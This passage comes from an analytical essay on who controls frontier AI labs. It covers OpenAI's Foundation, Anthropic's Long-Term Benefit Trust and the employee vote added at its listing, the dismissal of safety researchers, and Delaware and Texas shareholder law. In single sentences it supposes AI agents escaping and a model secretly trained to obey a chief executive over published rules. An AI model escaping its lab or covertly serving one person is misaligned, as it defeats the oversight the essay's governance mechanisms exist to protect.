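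The Foundation can fix a lack of staff without anyone's permission. Under the California memorandum, the Group must supply reasonable staff and services free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. Any shortage would therefore be one the Foundation chose or at least tolerated.

The critics also object that OpenAI declared Astra a critical cyber risk before its risk rules specified any safeguards for models at that level, and they believe the company improvised them. They regard its newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, as a weaker version of the same rules. OpenAI (2026) says the framework explains how it meets legal requirements and that the older rules remain the foundation. After the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement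 learning run continues. This would move the checks to training, where the summer's failures happened. But OpenAI wrote these guidelines itself and could presumably loosen them unless the committee insisted on keeping them.

### Three researchers lose their jobs

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information and denied that the decision was related to safety concerns or speaking out. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the three had written to the company's safety oversight groups with a different account. Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni, who had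 been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

Outsiders can't settle who is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence. It needs some rules on confidential information, and an employee can care about safety and still break them. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they matter for control because a part-time committee learns about problems from staff, and the researchers feared that OpenAI's handling of the affair would discourage others from speaking up. The committee could reduce that risk by having staff report to it directly and reviewing any dismissal of a safety researcher before it takes effect.

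The episode also shows the limits of employees as a check on management. In 2023, more than 90% of the staff threatened to leave together, and the board reinstated Sam Altman as CEO. Three employees threatening to leave would not have the same leverage.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued it in 2024, accusing Altman and others of abandoning the charitable purpose for which he had given money. In March 2025 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, refused to block the restructuring while the case continued. The trial took place in spring 2026.

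The lawsuit has not changed who controls OpenAI. Four months after Kolter's testimony, Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation still held its Class N shares and that nobody had amended the Group's charter since the restructuring. But the case has made public Sutskever's memo, Kolter's two delays, and emails from 2017. That year, long before OpenAI had a product to sell, its founders were arguing about a for-profit company that Musk wanted to lead. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk in an email that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence, and in the same email they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

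In February 2025, Musk led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and the board rejected the offer. The Financial Times reported at the time that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against him. The Class N shares make a hostile takeover by Musk or anyone else almost impossible. But Not For Private Gain adds that if the directors were loyal mainly to the company, the same shares would simply protect its management from large stockholders.

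### Altman's position and the planned listing

Altman has less formal control than almost any other founder of a frontier lab. He has one vote of nine on the Group's board and one of eleven on the Foundation's. In 2024 there were reports that he would receive equity worth billions of dollars, but according to Transformer he took none in the restructuring. He does own stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, such as the fusion company Helion Energy. His power comes from his job, from the staff and investors who want him in it, and from directors' knowledge that most of the board members who dismissed him in 2023 lost their seats.

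OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees in August 2026 that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. Founders who want supervoting shares usually ask for them when their company goes public. At OpenAI, any new class of shares with a vote on directors would need the Foundation's written approval. If the new class reduced the Foundation's own rights, the attorneys general would also get their 21 days' notice. Altman could therefore gain control through the listing only if the Foundation's directors agreed.

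New shares would also dilute the Foundation's stake. If it fell to 15%, the other shareholders would need about 78% of their shares to reach two thirds, compared with about 90% in 2025. If Microsoft and the early investors sold to the public, the power to remove directors would pass to funds that have not promised to put safety first. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's rights and the committee's contract will survive the listing.

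A stock market listing would also change the pressures of 2023. Employees would no longer depend on a single share sale that investors could cancel, so they might worry less about a change of leader. But if the board dismissed a popular chief executive, the share price would fall within minutes, and shareholders would see how much they had lost.

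## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: trustees who elect most directors

OpenAI's Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on that board. Anthropic gave this job to people outside its board. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has places for five trustees, who have no stake in the company and can elect four of its seven directors. Since Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, however, employees can overrule the trust on at least one of those four seats, and without that seat the trust has no majority.

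### The Class T share

The directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh the public's interests, but stockholders, who may not care about the public, ordinarily elect them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted to give directors "the requisite accountability and incentives" to balance public and stockholder interests. Anthropic therefore created Class T stock when it closed a funding round in 2023, and gave all of it to the trust. Class T has no economic value and no vote on general stockholder matters.

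*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes how the trust gained its board seats in stages. The first plan let it fill one of five seats, rising to three as the company passed certain dates and fundraising totals, with a majority guaranteed within four years. The board later grew to seven seats, four of them for the trust to fill. The trust appointed its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024. It added Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025 and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, in early 2026. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, which gave it four directors for the first time.

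A slow start let the founders and investors see how the trustees behaved before giving them control. It also left the trust without a majority during nearly three years of rapid progress in AI.

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. If a simple majority can decide these elections, three of the five trustees could decline to renew the other two and replace them with like-minded people within a year. Danish foundations have the same weakness when their boards choose their own members. Short terms make it easier to drop an inattentive trustee, but also one who keeps raising objections.

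### What the trustees may do

Anthropic's filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI. They can't order a halt to a training run or dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. To remove him, they would have to persuade a majority of the board or replace directors who refused.

The trustees also can't lawfully give orders to the directors they elect. Delaware law requires directors to use their own judgement for the company as a whole, whoever elected them. The trustees' influence therefore comes from choosing directors whose judgement they trust, and from the directors knowing that the trustees can replace them. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the trustees also advise management on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks.

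Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. The charter in force just before the listing gave the trust a weaker power. loops found that the company had to notify the trust before taking certain steps, including transferring a sufficiently capable model or most of the company's shares. The trust could then try to stop the step through its directors.

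Advance notice of a model transfer is still valuable because a transfer is one of the few decisions at a lab that nobody can reverse. Few other labs are known to have promised any outside body as much, but the rule works only if executives obey it.

The directors the trust elected may be better placed than its trustees to spot a problem. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL, and Hastings is the lead independent director. But none of the three has worked as an AI researcher, so they depend on Anthropic's staff to explain what its models can do.

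### When the trust and the board disagree

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the company's directors. It says "generally" because the listing introduced an exception. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes how the exception works.

If the trust wants to replace a director it considers too close to Amodei with a tougher one, and he holds a "designated" seat, the nominating committee of Anthropic's board can refuse to approve the removal. The employees then vote on the removal through their Class E shares. The committee can also send the trust's choice of a new designated director to an employee vote. It can't send a removal to the employees if the removal is for cause, meaning that the trust accuses the director of misconduct.

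Anthropic issues Class E to its employees but not to its co-founders. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned class as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. That fairly describes this procedure, in which the employees choose between the trust and the committee when the two disagree.

News coverage is unclear about how many seats are designated, though 凤凰网's wording suggests one of the four. Even one would remove the trust's certain majority. The trust could fill three seats alone, the founders would control three through their 50.1% of the general vote, and the designated director would decide any vote that split the two groups. If two seats were designated, the trust would have fewer secure seats than the founders.

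If a designated director sided with the founders, they would have four votes out of seven. The trust could replace its other three directors, but the founders would still have a majority. To regain its own majority, the trust would need the consent of the nominating committee, on which Amodei's sister Daniela sits, or the support of the employees.

The trust's directors might try to change the committee instead, since a board normally chooses the members of its own committees. They would need four votes, and in a dispute over removal, the fourth would have to come from the director the trust was trying to remove.

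The share of employees who must agree is also unclear, and the rule for people who don't vote could matter as much as the percentage. Suppose Anthropic had 100 employees, and 35 backed the committee, 25 backed the trust and 40 didn't vote. If a majority of votes cast decides, the committee wins. If overruling the trust takes a majority of all employees, the trust wins. If the trust needs a majority of all employees to get its way, it loses, even though only 35 opposed it.

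The employee vote has advantages. Trustees who choose their own successors could become reckless or foolish, and somebody should be able to resist them. Employees know the company better than any outsider, and there are thousands of them, so one person can't easily control how they vote. Amodei couldn't overrule the trust alone, because he would need the committee to object and the employees to agree with the committee.

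But he is also the employees' boss. He talks to them regularly, and his managers decide their pay and promotions. The founders can't vote Class E shares themselves, but they can influence who holds them through hiring and dismissals. If AI systems take over much of Anthropic's work and its staff shrinks, a smaller and more carefully chosen group would have the deciding vote. It would help to let recently dismissed employees vote and to have an outside firm run a secret ballot.

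### Who can change or end the trust

In 2023 Anthropic called the trust an experiment and let large majorities of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power. An earlier charter set it at 75% of the votes at first, and later at 85% for one way of making changes.

The rules had changed by October 2026, when the charter, as loops read it, gave stockholders no way to override the trust. They could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. loops suspected that the trust agreement, the private document that governs the trustees, still contained a way to dissolve the trust. The charter also mentioned an unpublished voting agreement, which could in principle have required the trust to choose directors in a particular way. Private companies usually end such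 agreements when they go public.

| Rule | Earlier charters | Charter just before the listing | Since the listing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directors the trust elects | One of five, rising over time | Four of seven | Four of seven, with an employee vote possible on designated seats |
| Ending the trust's power without its consent | 75% of stockholder votes, later 85% on one route | No route in the charter, but perhaps one in the trust agreement | The filing allows for Class T to end or change hands |

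The listing filing also covers what happens if the Class T share disappears or passes to someone else. KSL quotes Anthropic's reason as being to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the new holder didn't share the company's mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but these would be a poor substitute for the trust because they leave directors so much discretion.

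The listing changed who could use any stockholder override that survives in the trust agreement. Ordinary investors can no longer reach half of the general vote without the founders, so they could not meet a 75% or 85% threshold alone. That removes the fear that investors would abolish the trust to increase their profits. Amazon and Google couldn't vote their large stakes on an override anyway.

The founders may be much closer to the threshold for an override than they were. If their special votes counted, they would start with 50.1% and need half of the other stockholders' votes to reach 75%, or about 70% of them to reach 85%. This is only an illustration, since the current rule may exclude the founders' share or require the employees' consent. But an override that once required broad agreement among stockholders could now require little more than the founders and a few large funds.

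Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The vote on designated directors gives them at least one way to do so. It matters more whether they could also end the trust, because they would then seldom need to outvote it. Anthropic could settle that question by publishing the trust agreement and explaining in plain language who can change it.

### A thin trust during a critical autumn

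Four directors chosen by the trust served together for only about five weeks in 2026. One of them, Kreps, left the board in May, which loops attributes to a probable conflict of interest. The trust had not replaced him when Anthropic filed for its listing in late October, so for five months the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders.

The chief executive could still break ties then, so Amodei would have decided any question that divided the two groups, unless he had a conflict of interest. No such split is publicly known. But the group with the most reason to question the founders' 50.1% vote and the employee vote was one director short during the months when the company designed them.

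The trust was also short of trustees. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, left in August. Only three of the five places were then filled, by Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and the trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation. The physicist Christopher Stubbs joined them in October, leaving one place empty.

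The trust probably had to approve the new limit on its own power, because the change seems to weaken the rights of Class T, and Delaware law lets a class vote on such a change. If so, the trustees voted for it, possibly for good reasons. They could have seen the employee vote as a fair concession for the trust to survive the listing, or as a sensible check on themselves. The trustees of the Reuters Founders Share also used their discretion to approve an exception to the rule they were responsible for upholding.

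Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, which raises a different problem. Trustees hold no equity, according to Anthropic (2026), so they don't gain from a higher share price, but they could gain from a well-paid job at the company. A trustee who hoped for one would have reason to stay on good terms with its executives. Nothing suggests that this affected Cuéllar's decisions during his seven months as a trustee. Barring trustees from working for Anthropic for two or three years after they leave would remove the doubt and have few drawbacks.

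There is no public case of the trust removing a director or overruling management. Its publicly known actions are appointments and advice. The trustees reportedly advised Anthropic on the limited release of its Mythos model in 2026. In *Anthropic goes public*, Vonk (2026) mentions that the founders' example of moving slowly for safety was a model they had held back over its cyber capabilities. The trustees and managers seem to have agreed in that case, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the managers had wanted a quick release.

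A quiet record is hard to interpret. The trust may have changed decisions in private, and a chief executive may drop a plan because they expect the trust to object. The trust may also have gone along with whatever management proposed. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with a commentary from the trust, which gives the trustees a regular chance to tell the public about disagreements. The commentary would be more useful if it also listed the notices the trustees had received and any advice the company had rejected.

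### The critics and the designers

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety promises, warned in 2024 that the trust might be powerless. Anthropic had said publicly that stockholders could change the trust, but not how many would have to agree, and nobody outside the company had seen the trust agreement. He asked Anthropic to publish it. More than two years later, loops made the same request and thought the listing might finally make the documents public.

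The trust has since elected directors, which answers the simplest version of the criticism, but the rest still applies. To judge the trust's strength, an outsider also needs to know who can take away its right to choose four directors.

Some critics also worried about a clause that lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, enforce the trust agreement. They thought it might give investors an indirect way to disempower the trustees. The lawyers who designed the trust, including John Morley of Yale Law School, present the clause as a way to hold trustees to their purpose. Both views could be right. Someone must be able to act against trustees who ignore the mission, but it is odd to give that power to the company they supervise.

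Anthropic defended the override as a safeguard for an untested design. That was a reasonable argument in 2023, when a badly drafted trust could have wrecked a young company and the trustees had no track record. It is weaker now that Anthropic is one of the world's most valuable companies. A company can keep a way to repair its structure and still publish the rules for doing so, as any public company does when it files its charter.

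Mowshowitz makes a different complaint, that the LTBT "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds support his view. Anthropic says the trustees' expertise includes AI safety, but the four serving in late October came from global health, national security, economics and physics. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was one of the first five trustees, but he left in 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

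This mix of people may be less of a problem for preventing one-person control than Mowshowitz suggests. Trustees must recognise when an executive is gathering too much power and be unafraid to say so, and a former central banker may do that better than a machine learning researcher. But some abuses would be technical, and trustees without specialist help would struggle to tell, for example, whether someone had trained a model to obey Amodei over the company's published rules. At least one trustee should be able to question the researchers directly, or the trust should have its own technical staff.

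In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) interviewed Harvard Law School professor Roberto Tallarita about the filing. Tallarita has been sceptical of such structures since the OpenAI crisis. In 2023 he argued that unusual governance can't by itself hold back the profit motive, and warned of "amoral drift", the tendency of market pressure to push a company with a social mission towards ordinary commercial behaviour.

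Anthropic's financial commitments could cause this without anyone attacking the trust or any stockholder voting against it. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic needs fast growth to pay for them, and directors who wanted to slow down would face contracts that management had already signed. The directors elected by the trust could gradually conclude, through a series of sensible decisions, that the company couldn't afford to stop.

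Tallarita's argument is a strong reason not to rely on the trust to make Anthropic cautious, but a weaker reason to doubt that the trust can limit one person's power. Commercial pressure pushes the company towards growth but doesn't require Amodei to be in charge. Investors would probably accept another capable chief executive, and might even support trustees who wanted to replace him for abusing his position.

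### Could the trustees survive a staff revolt?

If the trustees came to believe that Amodei was misusing Anthropic's models and had lied to the board about it, they would first need directors willing to dismiss him. With all seven seats filled, the four directors they elect could do it if they agreed. With one of those four seats empty, as in the months before the listing, the remaining three would be only half the board and would need a vote from one of the other three directors.

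If one of the trust's seats were empty, the result of a board vote could depend on who attends. Under Delaware's usual rules, a vote counts only if a majority of the full board attends, here four of seven directors, and a majority of those present decides. If Amodei stayed away and the other two stockholder-elected directors came, the trust's three directors could outvote them three to two. If all three stockholder-elected directors stayed away, the trust's directors couldn't hold a valid meeting. Anthropic's rules may differ, but an empty seat would weaken the trust under most alternatives.

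Anthropic's directors might find it harder to enforce a vote to dismiss the chief executive than to win it. OpenAI's directors also had the legal right to dismiss their chief executive, but they gave way when more than nine tenths of the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and the other founders would be natural leaders. All seven founders left OpenAI to start Anthropic, so a threat to leave again would be credible.

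The trustees would have some advantages over OpenAI's old board. They wouldn't have to act in a single weekend, so they could appoint tougher directors over several months, have them gather evidence, and find a successor before anyone voted. Investors would also find it harder to cut off the company's money, because a new chief executive could keep paying salaries and computing bills for a long time. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October. The company's listing and the private sale alongside it raised roughly $117 billion more. Anthropic (2026) announced the listing's closing on 20 November.

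The effect of the listing is uncertain. Anthropic's employees don't depend on a single share sale the way OpenAI's did in 2023. But those who left would probably keep the shares they had already earned and could eventually sell them on the market, so leaving would cost them less than it would at a private company.

The outcome would also depend on who was ready to hire Anthropic's staff. Amazon and Google have computers, money and large stakes in Anthropic, and either would want its researchers. But their stakes alone don't give them the kind of rights to Claude that Microsoft had to OpenAI's technology in 2023. Staff who moved might have to rebuild much of Claude, which would take long enough to give both sides time to negotiate.

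If the trust tried to replace a designated director as a first step towards dismissing Amodei, the committee could call a Class E vote, in which employees could stop the plan without threatening to resign. OpenAI never had such a vote. The trustees would also learn how much support they had before they risked the company. Whatever the result, they would have to make their case to employees, which OpenAI's board refused to do until it was too late. The danger is that Amodei would also learn of the plan and would still be in charge of the models while employees decided.

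The other five founders would probably decide the outcome. If several of them publicly agreed with the trustees, many employees would hesitate, because people they respected and worked with daily would be confirming the accusation. If all seven founders stood together, the trust would most likely have to take Amodei back, whatever the charter allowed. The trustees therefore need to know those five well before any crisis, and to have a way to hear from them without going through the chief executive.

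## Who can enforce the limits: courts, attorneys general and stock exchanges

Suppose a lab's charter requires executives to notify a trust before they transfer a powerful model, and they transfer one in secret. To enforce the rule, the trustees would have to discover the transfer, persuade a court that they had standing (the right to sue), and pay for litigation that could last years. Stockholders have standing to enforce most duties that directors owe, and attorneys general have standing to enforce the duties of charities. Stock exchanges enforce their own listing rules. Stockholders' position has weakened considerably since 2024, and much of the change followed a court ruling against Musk.

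### How Delaware reviews a controller's deals

Directors and controlling stockholders owe the company a duty of loyalty, so they must not use their power to enrich themselves at its expense. A stockholder who thinks they have done so can sue on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any money recovered goes to the company.

The outcome of a lawsuit often depends on how closely the judge examines the decision. For ordinary decisions, Delaware judges apply the business judgment rule, which presumes that the directors acted loyally, and most suits fail early. When a controller is on both sides of a deal, judges have traditionally applied a much stricter test, entire fairness, which requires the controller to prove that both the price and the process were fair. A judge can rarely decide that without a trial, so the plaintiffs can see documents and question witnesses, and the defendants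 have a reason to settle.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026) recounts how controllers could soften this test. Under rulings from 1985 and 1994, approval by an independent committee, or by a majority of the other stockholders, only shifted the burden of proof to the plaintiff. In 2014 the court allowed the business judgment rule for a buyout if the controller made the deal conditional on both approvals. In 2024, in a case about the dating company Match Group, it required both approvals for the rule to apply to any deal that gives a controller a special benefit.

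Delaware's legislature overturned the Match ruling within a year. Senate Bill 21, which became law in March 2025, protects most controller deals from damages and court orders if either a committee or the disinterested stockholders approve them. Only a deal that takes a company private still needs both. The committee must have at least two members and the power to reject the deal. A controller who gets neither approval must still show that the deal is fair.

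SB 21 also narrowed the definition of a controlling stockholder. Judges used to apply the term to anyone who actually dominated the board, even with a fairly small stake. A person now needs a majority of the votes, the right to choose most directors, or at least a third of the votes combined with enough managerial power to have the same effect as a majority. Zuckerberg qualifies at Meta, and Anthropic's Founder LLC and the OpenAI Foundation probably do too. Altman doesn't qualify without shares, however much he influences OpenAI's directors, but he still owes duties as a director and officer.

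Thomas Rutledge, a stockholder in the energy company Clearway, challenged the law. Clearway had paid its majority owner $117 million for an asset related to a wind project, with a committee's approval but no vote by outside stockholders. Rutledge argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally reduced the powers of the Court of Chancery and taken away a claim he already had. In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that Chancery could still hear his case, but under a standard the legislature was entitled to set.

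SB 21 could make a large difference in the dispute over Meta's non-voting shares. Meta's other stockholders had no vote on the plan, so under the Match ruling a judge would have examined whether it was fair. Under SB 21, the committee's approval may be enough. Even if the judge decided that Tony Xu's friendship with Zuckerberg disqualified him, the other two members' votes could still protect the plan. The plaintiffs would then have to show another flaw, such as that the committee had no real power to refuse or acted in bad faith. They could still win, and Chancery's order against Cloudflare's restructuring shows that founders still lose such cases.

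SB 21 also makes it harder for stockholders to get evidence before they sue. According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!* (2026), the law limits their demands for company records. These demands now mostly yield formal documents such as board minutes, and a careful controller can keep an improper plan out of those. The text messages that embarrassed Facebook before it dropped its share plan in 2017 came out during the lawsuit.

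### Musk's pay at Tesla

Richard Tornetta owned nine Tesla shares when he sued over Musk's pay plan in 2018. According to *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's 2018 Pay Package* (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2025), the plan offered Musk options on 1% of Tesla's shares for each of twelve sets of targets, and he had met them all by early 2023. Most of Tesla's disinterested stockholders had approved the plan.

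In January 2024 Kathaleen McCormick, head of the Court of Chancery, ruled that Musk was Tesla's controlling stockholder, although he had only about 22% of the votes. She also found that the stockholders had voted on his pay plan without knowing how close some directors were to him. Musk therefore had to prove that the plan, initially valued at about $56 billion, was fair. He failed (O'Connell, 2025, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk's Tesla Compensation Package*), and McCormick cancelled all of it.

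The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay in December 2025. He had already done the work, and the court held that cancelling the options could not put both sides back where they had started. According to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2025), the justices refused to treat his existing Tesla shares as payment for that work. They awarded one dollar in damages. According to Morris James (2026), they had "varying views" on whether Musk was liable and left the question open. SB 21 has largely settled it for new cases, since a stockholder with 22% of the votes and no right to choose most of the directors no longer counts as a controller.

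The appeal also cut the fee for the plaintiff's lawyers. McCormick had awarded them $345 million (Today's General Counsel, *Delaware Supreme Court Restricts Musk's Compensation Remedy*, 2026), but the Supreme Court gave them four times the ordinary value of their hours (Bell, Kristy and Grasso, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission*). That is probably enough to keep lawyers interested in such cases. Few small stockholders would sue without lawyers willing to work for a share of the winnings.

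A shareholder with only nine shares put the pay of the world's richest man in doubt for nearly two years. But the case took seven and a half years, and the remedy failed because of what had happened in the meantime. A controller who acts first and litigates later can benefit from this reasoning, especially at an AI lab, where a judge may be even less able to restore the earlier position.

Delaware suits can also concern safety. Directors who make no real effort to monitor a central risk to their company can be liable for the resulting damage to the company. In 2021 a judge let stockholders sue Boeing's directors over their oversight of the 737 MAX airliner after two crashes, and the case settled for $237.5 million. A lab's directors could face a similar suit if they ignored reports that its AI agents were escaping. But the plaintiffs would need to show harm to the company itself, which would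 be difficult if a controller had misused its models profitably.

### CBS: a board tries to dilute its controller

A board can also try to take away a controller's majority by giving other shareholders more votes. CBS's directors tried this in May 2018. Shari Redstone controlled about 79.6% of CBS's votes through her family's company, National Amusements, which owned only 10.3% of CBS's equity. The case file in *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc., et al* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2018) describes how she pressed CBS to merge with Viacom, which she also controlled.

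On 13 May a committee of five independent directors decided that the merger would be bad for the other stockholders. They feared that Redstone would replace the board and force the merger through, so they proposed a dividend of new voting shares for every stockholder, including the many who held non-voting stock. Nobody's economic stake would change, but the Redstones' share of the votes would fall to about 17%.

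The next day the directors asked Chancery to stop Redstone from interfering until the full board could vote on the dividend. An hour before the hearing, National Amusements told the court that it had used its votes to change CBS's bylaws. A dividend now needed approval from 90% of the directors at two meetings at least 20 business days apart. National Amusements had three of the fourteen directors, so the other eleven, or 79%, could no longer approve one alone.

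Chancellor Andre Bouchard refused the directors' request. He thought they had a plausible claim, particularly because CBS had told investors for years that it would have an independent board. But he believed the court could later undo an unfair bylaw, dismissal or merger, so the harm was not irreparable. He also saw a tension between two lines of precedent. One recognises a controller's right to defend its control, including by getting advance notice of a plan to dilute it. The other leaves open the possibility that a board may dilute a controller who is about to abuse that control. Advance notice makes this power hard to use, because the controller can dismiss the board before it acts.

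The board approved the dividend by 11 votes to 3 that evening, subject to a court's permission (Hals and Toonkel 2018, *CBS votes to end Redstone control, needs court approval*). The two sides settled in September and CBS dropped the dividend, according to a later stockholder complaint filed by Kessler Topaz (2020). No court ever decided whether the dividend was lawful. CBS and Viacom merged in 2019.

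Directors who discovered that a controller was misusing a lab's models could face the same race, and the controller would need only a signed consent to win it. A lab's charter could prevent this by, for example, suspending the controller's power to remove directors or change the bylaws for 60 days after a majority of the independent directors asks a court for help. Bouchard's approach of letting the controller act and reviewing the result afterwards is reasonable for a merger between media companies, but it would be risky if the controller could use the weeks before the review to copy a model.

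### What SpaceX's shareholders gave up in Texas

SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, within weeks of McCormick's ruling. The next year Texas passed Senate Bill 29, which lets listed companies set a minimum holding, of up to 3% of the stock, for shareholders who want to bring a derivative suit. SpaceX chose the full 3%, which was about 392 million shares worth some $53 billion at the offer price, according to its *S-1/A*, the listing document it amended in June 2026.

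Fortune observed that probably only Musk owned enough SpaceX stock to sue, and he would usually be the defendant. Other shareholders may combine their holdings to qualify, which would take about 6% of the stock Musk doesn't own. A few large funds could reach that threshold, but such funds rarely sue the companies they invest in. They would also bear the effort and expense of the case, while any award would go to SpaceX.

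A federal court has enforced a 3% share ownership threshold for derivative suits at another Texas company, Southwest Airlines. Vladimir Gusinsky, who brought the suit, held 100 of about 491 million shares, according to Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026). He first complained formally to the board in April 2025, before Southwest adopted the threshold, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Upholds Texas's Stock Ownership Threshold for Shareholder Derivative Claims* (2026). The court dismissed his case anyway in March 2026. Directors at a Texas company can therefore learn of a complaint and then adopt a threshold that makes the shareholder who filed it ineligible to sue.

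SpaceX's bylaws also restrict suits that shareholders bring for their own losses. Nearly every dispute with the company, its directors or Musk must go to the Texas Business Court. If another court issues a final ruling refusing to transfer a case there, the dispute goes to private arbitration in Houston. Shareholders can't bring a class action or ask for a jury. If an investor with $100,000 of stock loses 5% of it because of a misleading statement, few lawyers would take on SpaceX over $5,000, although thousands of such claims together could pay for a case.

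Delaware lets companies restrict where some claims can be brought. In 2020 its Supreme Court allowed charters to require that certain federal securities claims be filed in federal court, but SpaceX's rules go considerably further, according to The D&O Diary's *SpaceX's IPO Filing and the Expanding Use of Litigation Deterrence Provisions* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) once discouraged companies from making shareholders arbitrate their claims, but it had recently changed its policy. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026) identifies SpaceX as the first major new listing to use the change.

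| | Typical Delaware company | SpaceX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holding needed for a derivative suit | One share, owned since before the disputed decision | 3% of all shares, alone or as a group |
| Test when a controller benefits from a deal | Fairness, unless a committee or outside stockholders approved it | The shareholder must show fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers |
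| Where disputes go | Court of Chancery, with federal courts for many securities claims | Texas Business Court, then arbitration if another court won't transfer the case |
| Class actions | Allowed | Barred as far as the law permits |

The difference in the legal test matters as much as the threshold. Delaware judges can block a step that is legal but inequitable, which The Texas Lawbook contrasts with Texas's reliance on statutory presumptions in favour of directors and officers. The controlling shareholder of a Delaware company who arranged a lopsided deal might have to defend its price. A SpaceX shareholder would have to set out specific facts showing that Musk had committed something close to fraud, with little access to internal documents.

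Shareholders can't easily propose a vote either. A proposer must hold 3% of the voting shares for six months and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Musk has about 82% of the votes, so any other shareholder would have to ask for his support.

SpaceX's charter also gives up the company's claim to certain business opportunities that come to its directors. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) objects that Musk and some other directors would have no duty to refrain from competing with SpaceX. Musk might therefore be able to develop a new AI system at another of his companies without owing SpaceX's shareholders anything. Any promise SpaceX had made about its own models would not cover that system.

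Courts may strike down some of these rules. SpaceX argues that investors can waive their right to bring certain securities claims in federal court, but concedes that this view is untested. In Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*, lawyers said that shareholders would certainly challenge the arbitration system and that it could leave the company with an impractical number of separate cases. If a court struck down the arbitration system, investors who lost money would benefit most. The 3% threshold, which a federal ruling already supports, does more to protect Musk's control.

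Texas lets a company ask a judge at the start of a deal to confirm that the members of its special committee are independent, and anyone who disputes this later needs new facts. A merger between SpaceX and Tesla could be the first large test of this procedure, since Musk runs both. The two boards have formed special committees, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. An early ruling would give the companies certainty, but it would come before the committees have shown whether they will stand up to Musk.

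Other companies have followed Musk out of Delaware. Dell's shareholders approved a move to Texas in 2026, according to Law360's *Dell Shareholders Approve Legal Move To Texas*. Delaware earns much of its revenue from the companies registered there, and Cooley describes SB 21 as partly a response to fears that they would leave. The state's Supreme Court had made leaving easier in February 2025, when it ruled that Tripadvisor's controller did not have to prove that a move to Nevada was fair, since no particular lawsuit or deal was in prospect. A lab whose limits depend on Delaware's courts should therefore require the consent of its trust or foundation before moving.

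### Public benefit corporations: a duty few can enforce

Only stockholders, not the public, can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its stated purpose. Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law requires them to own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

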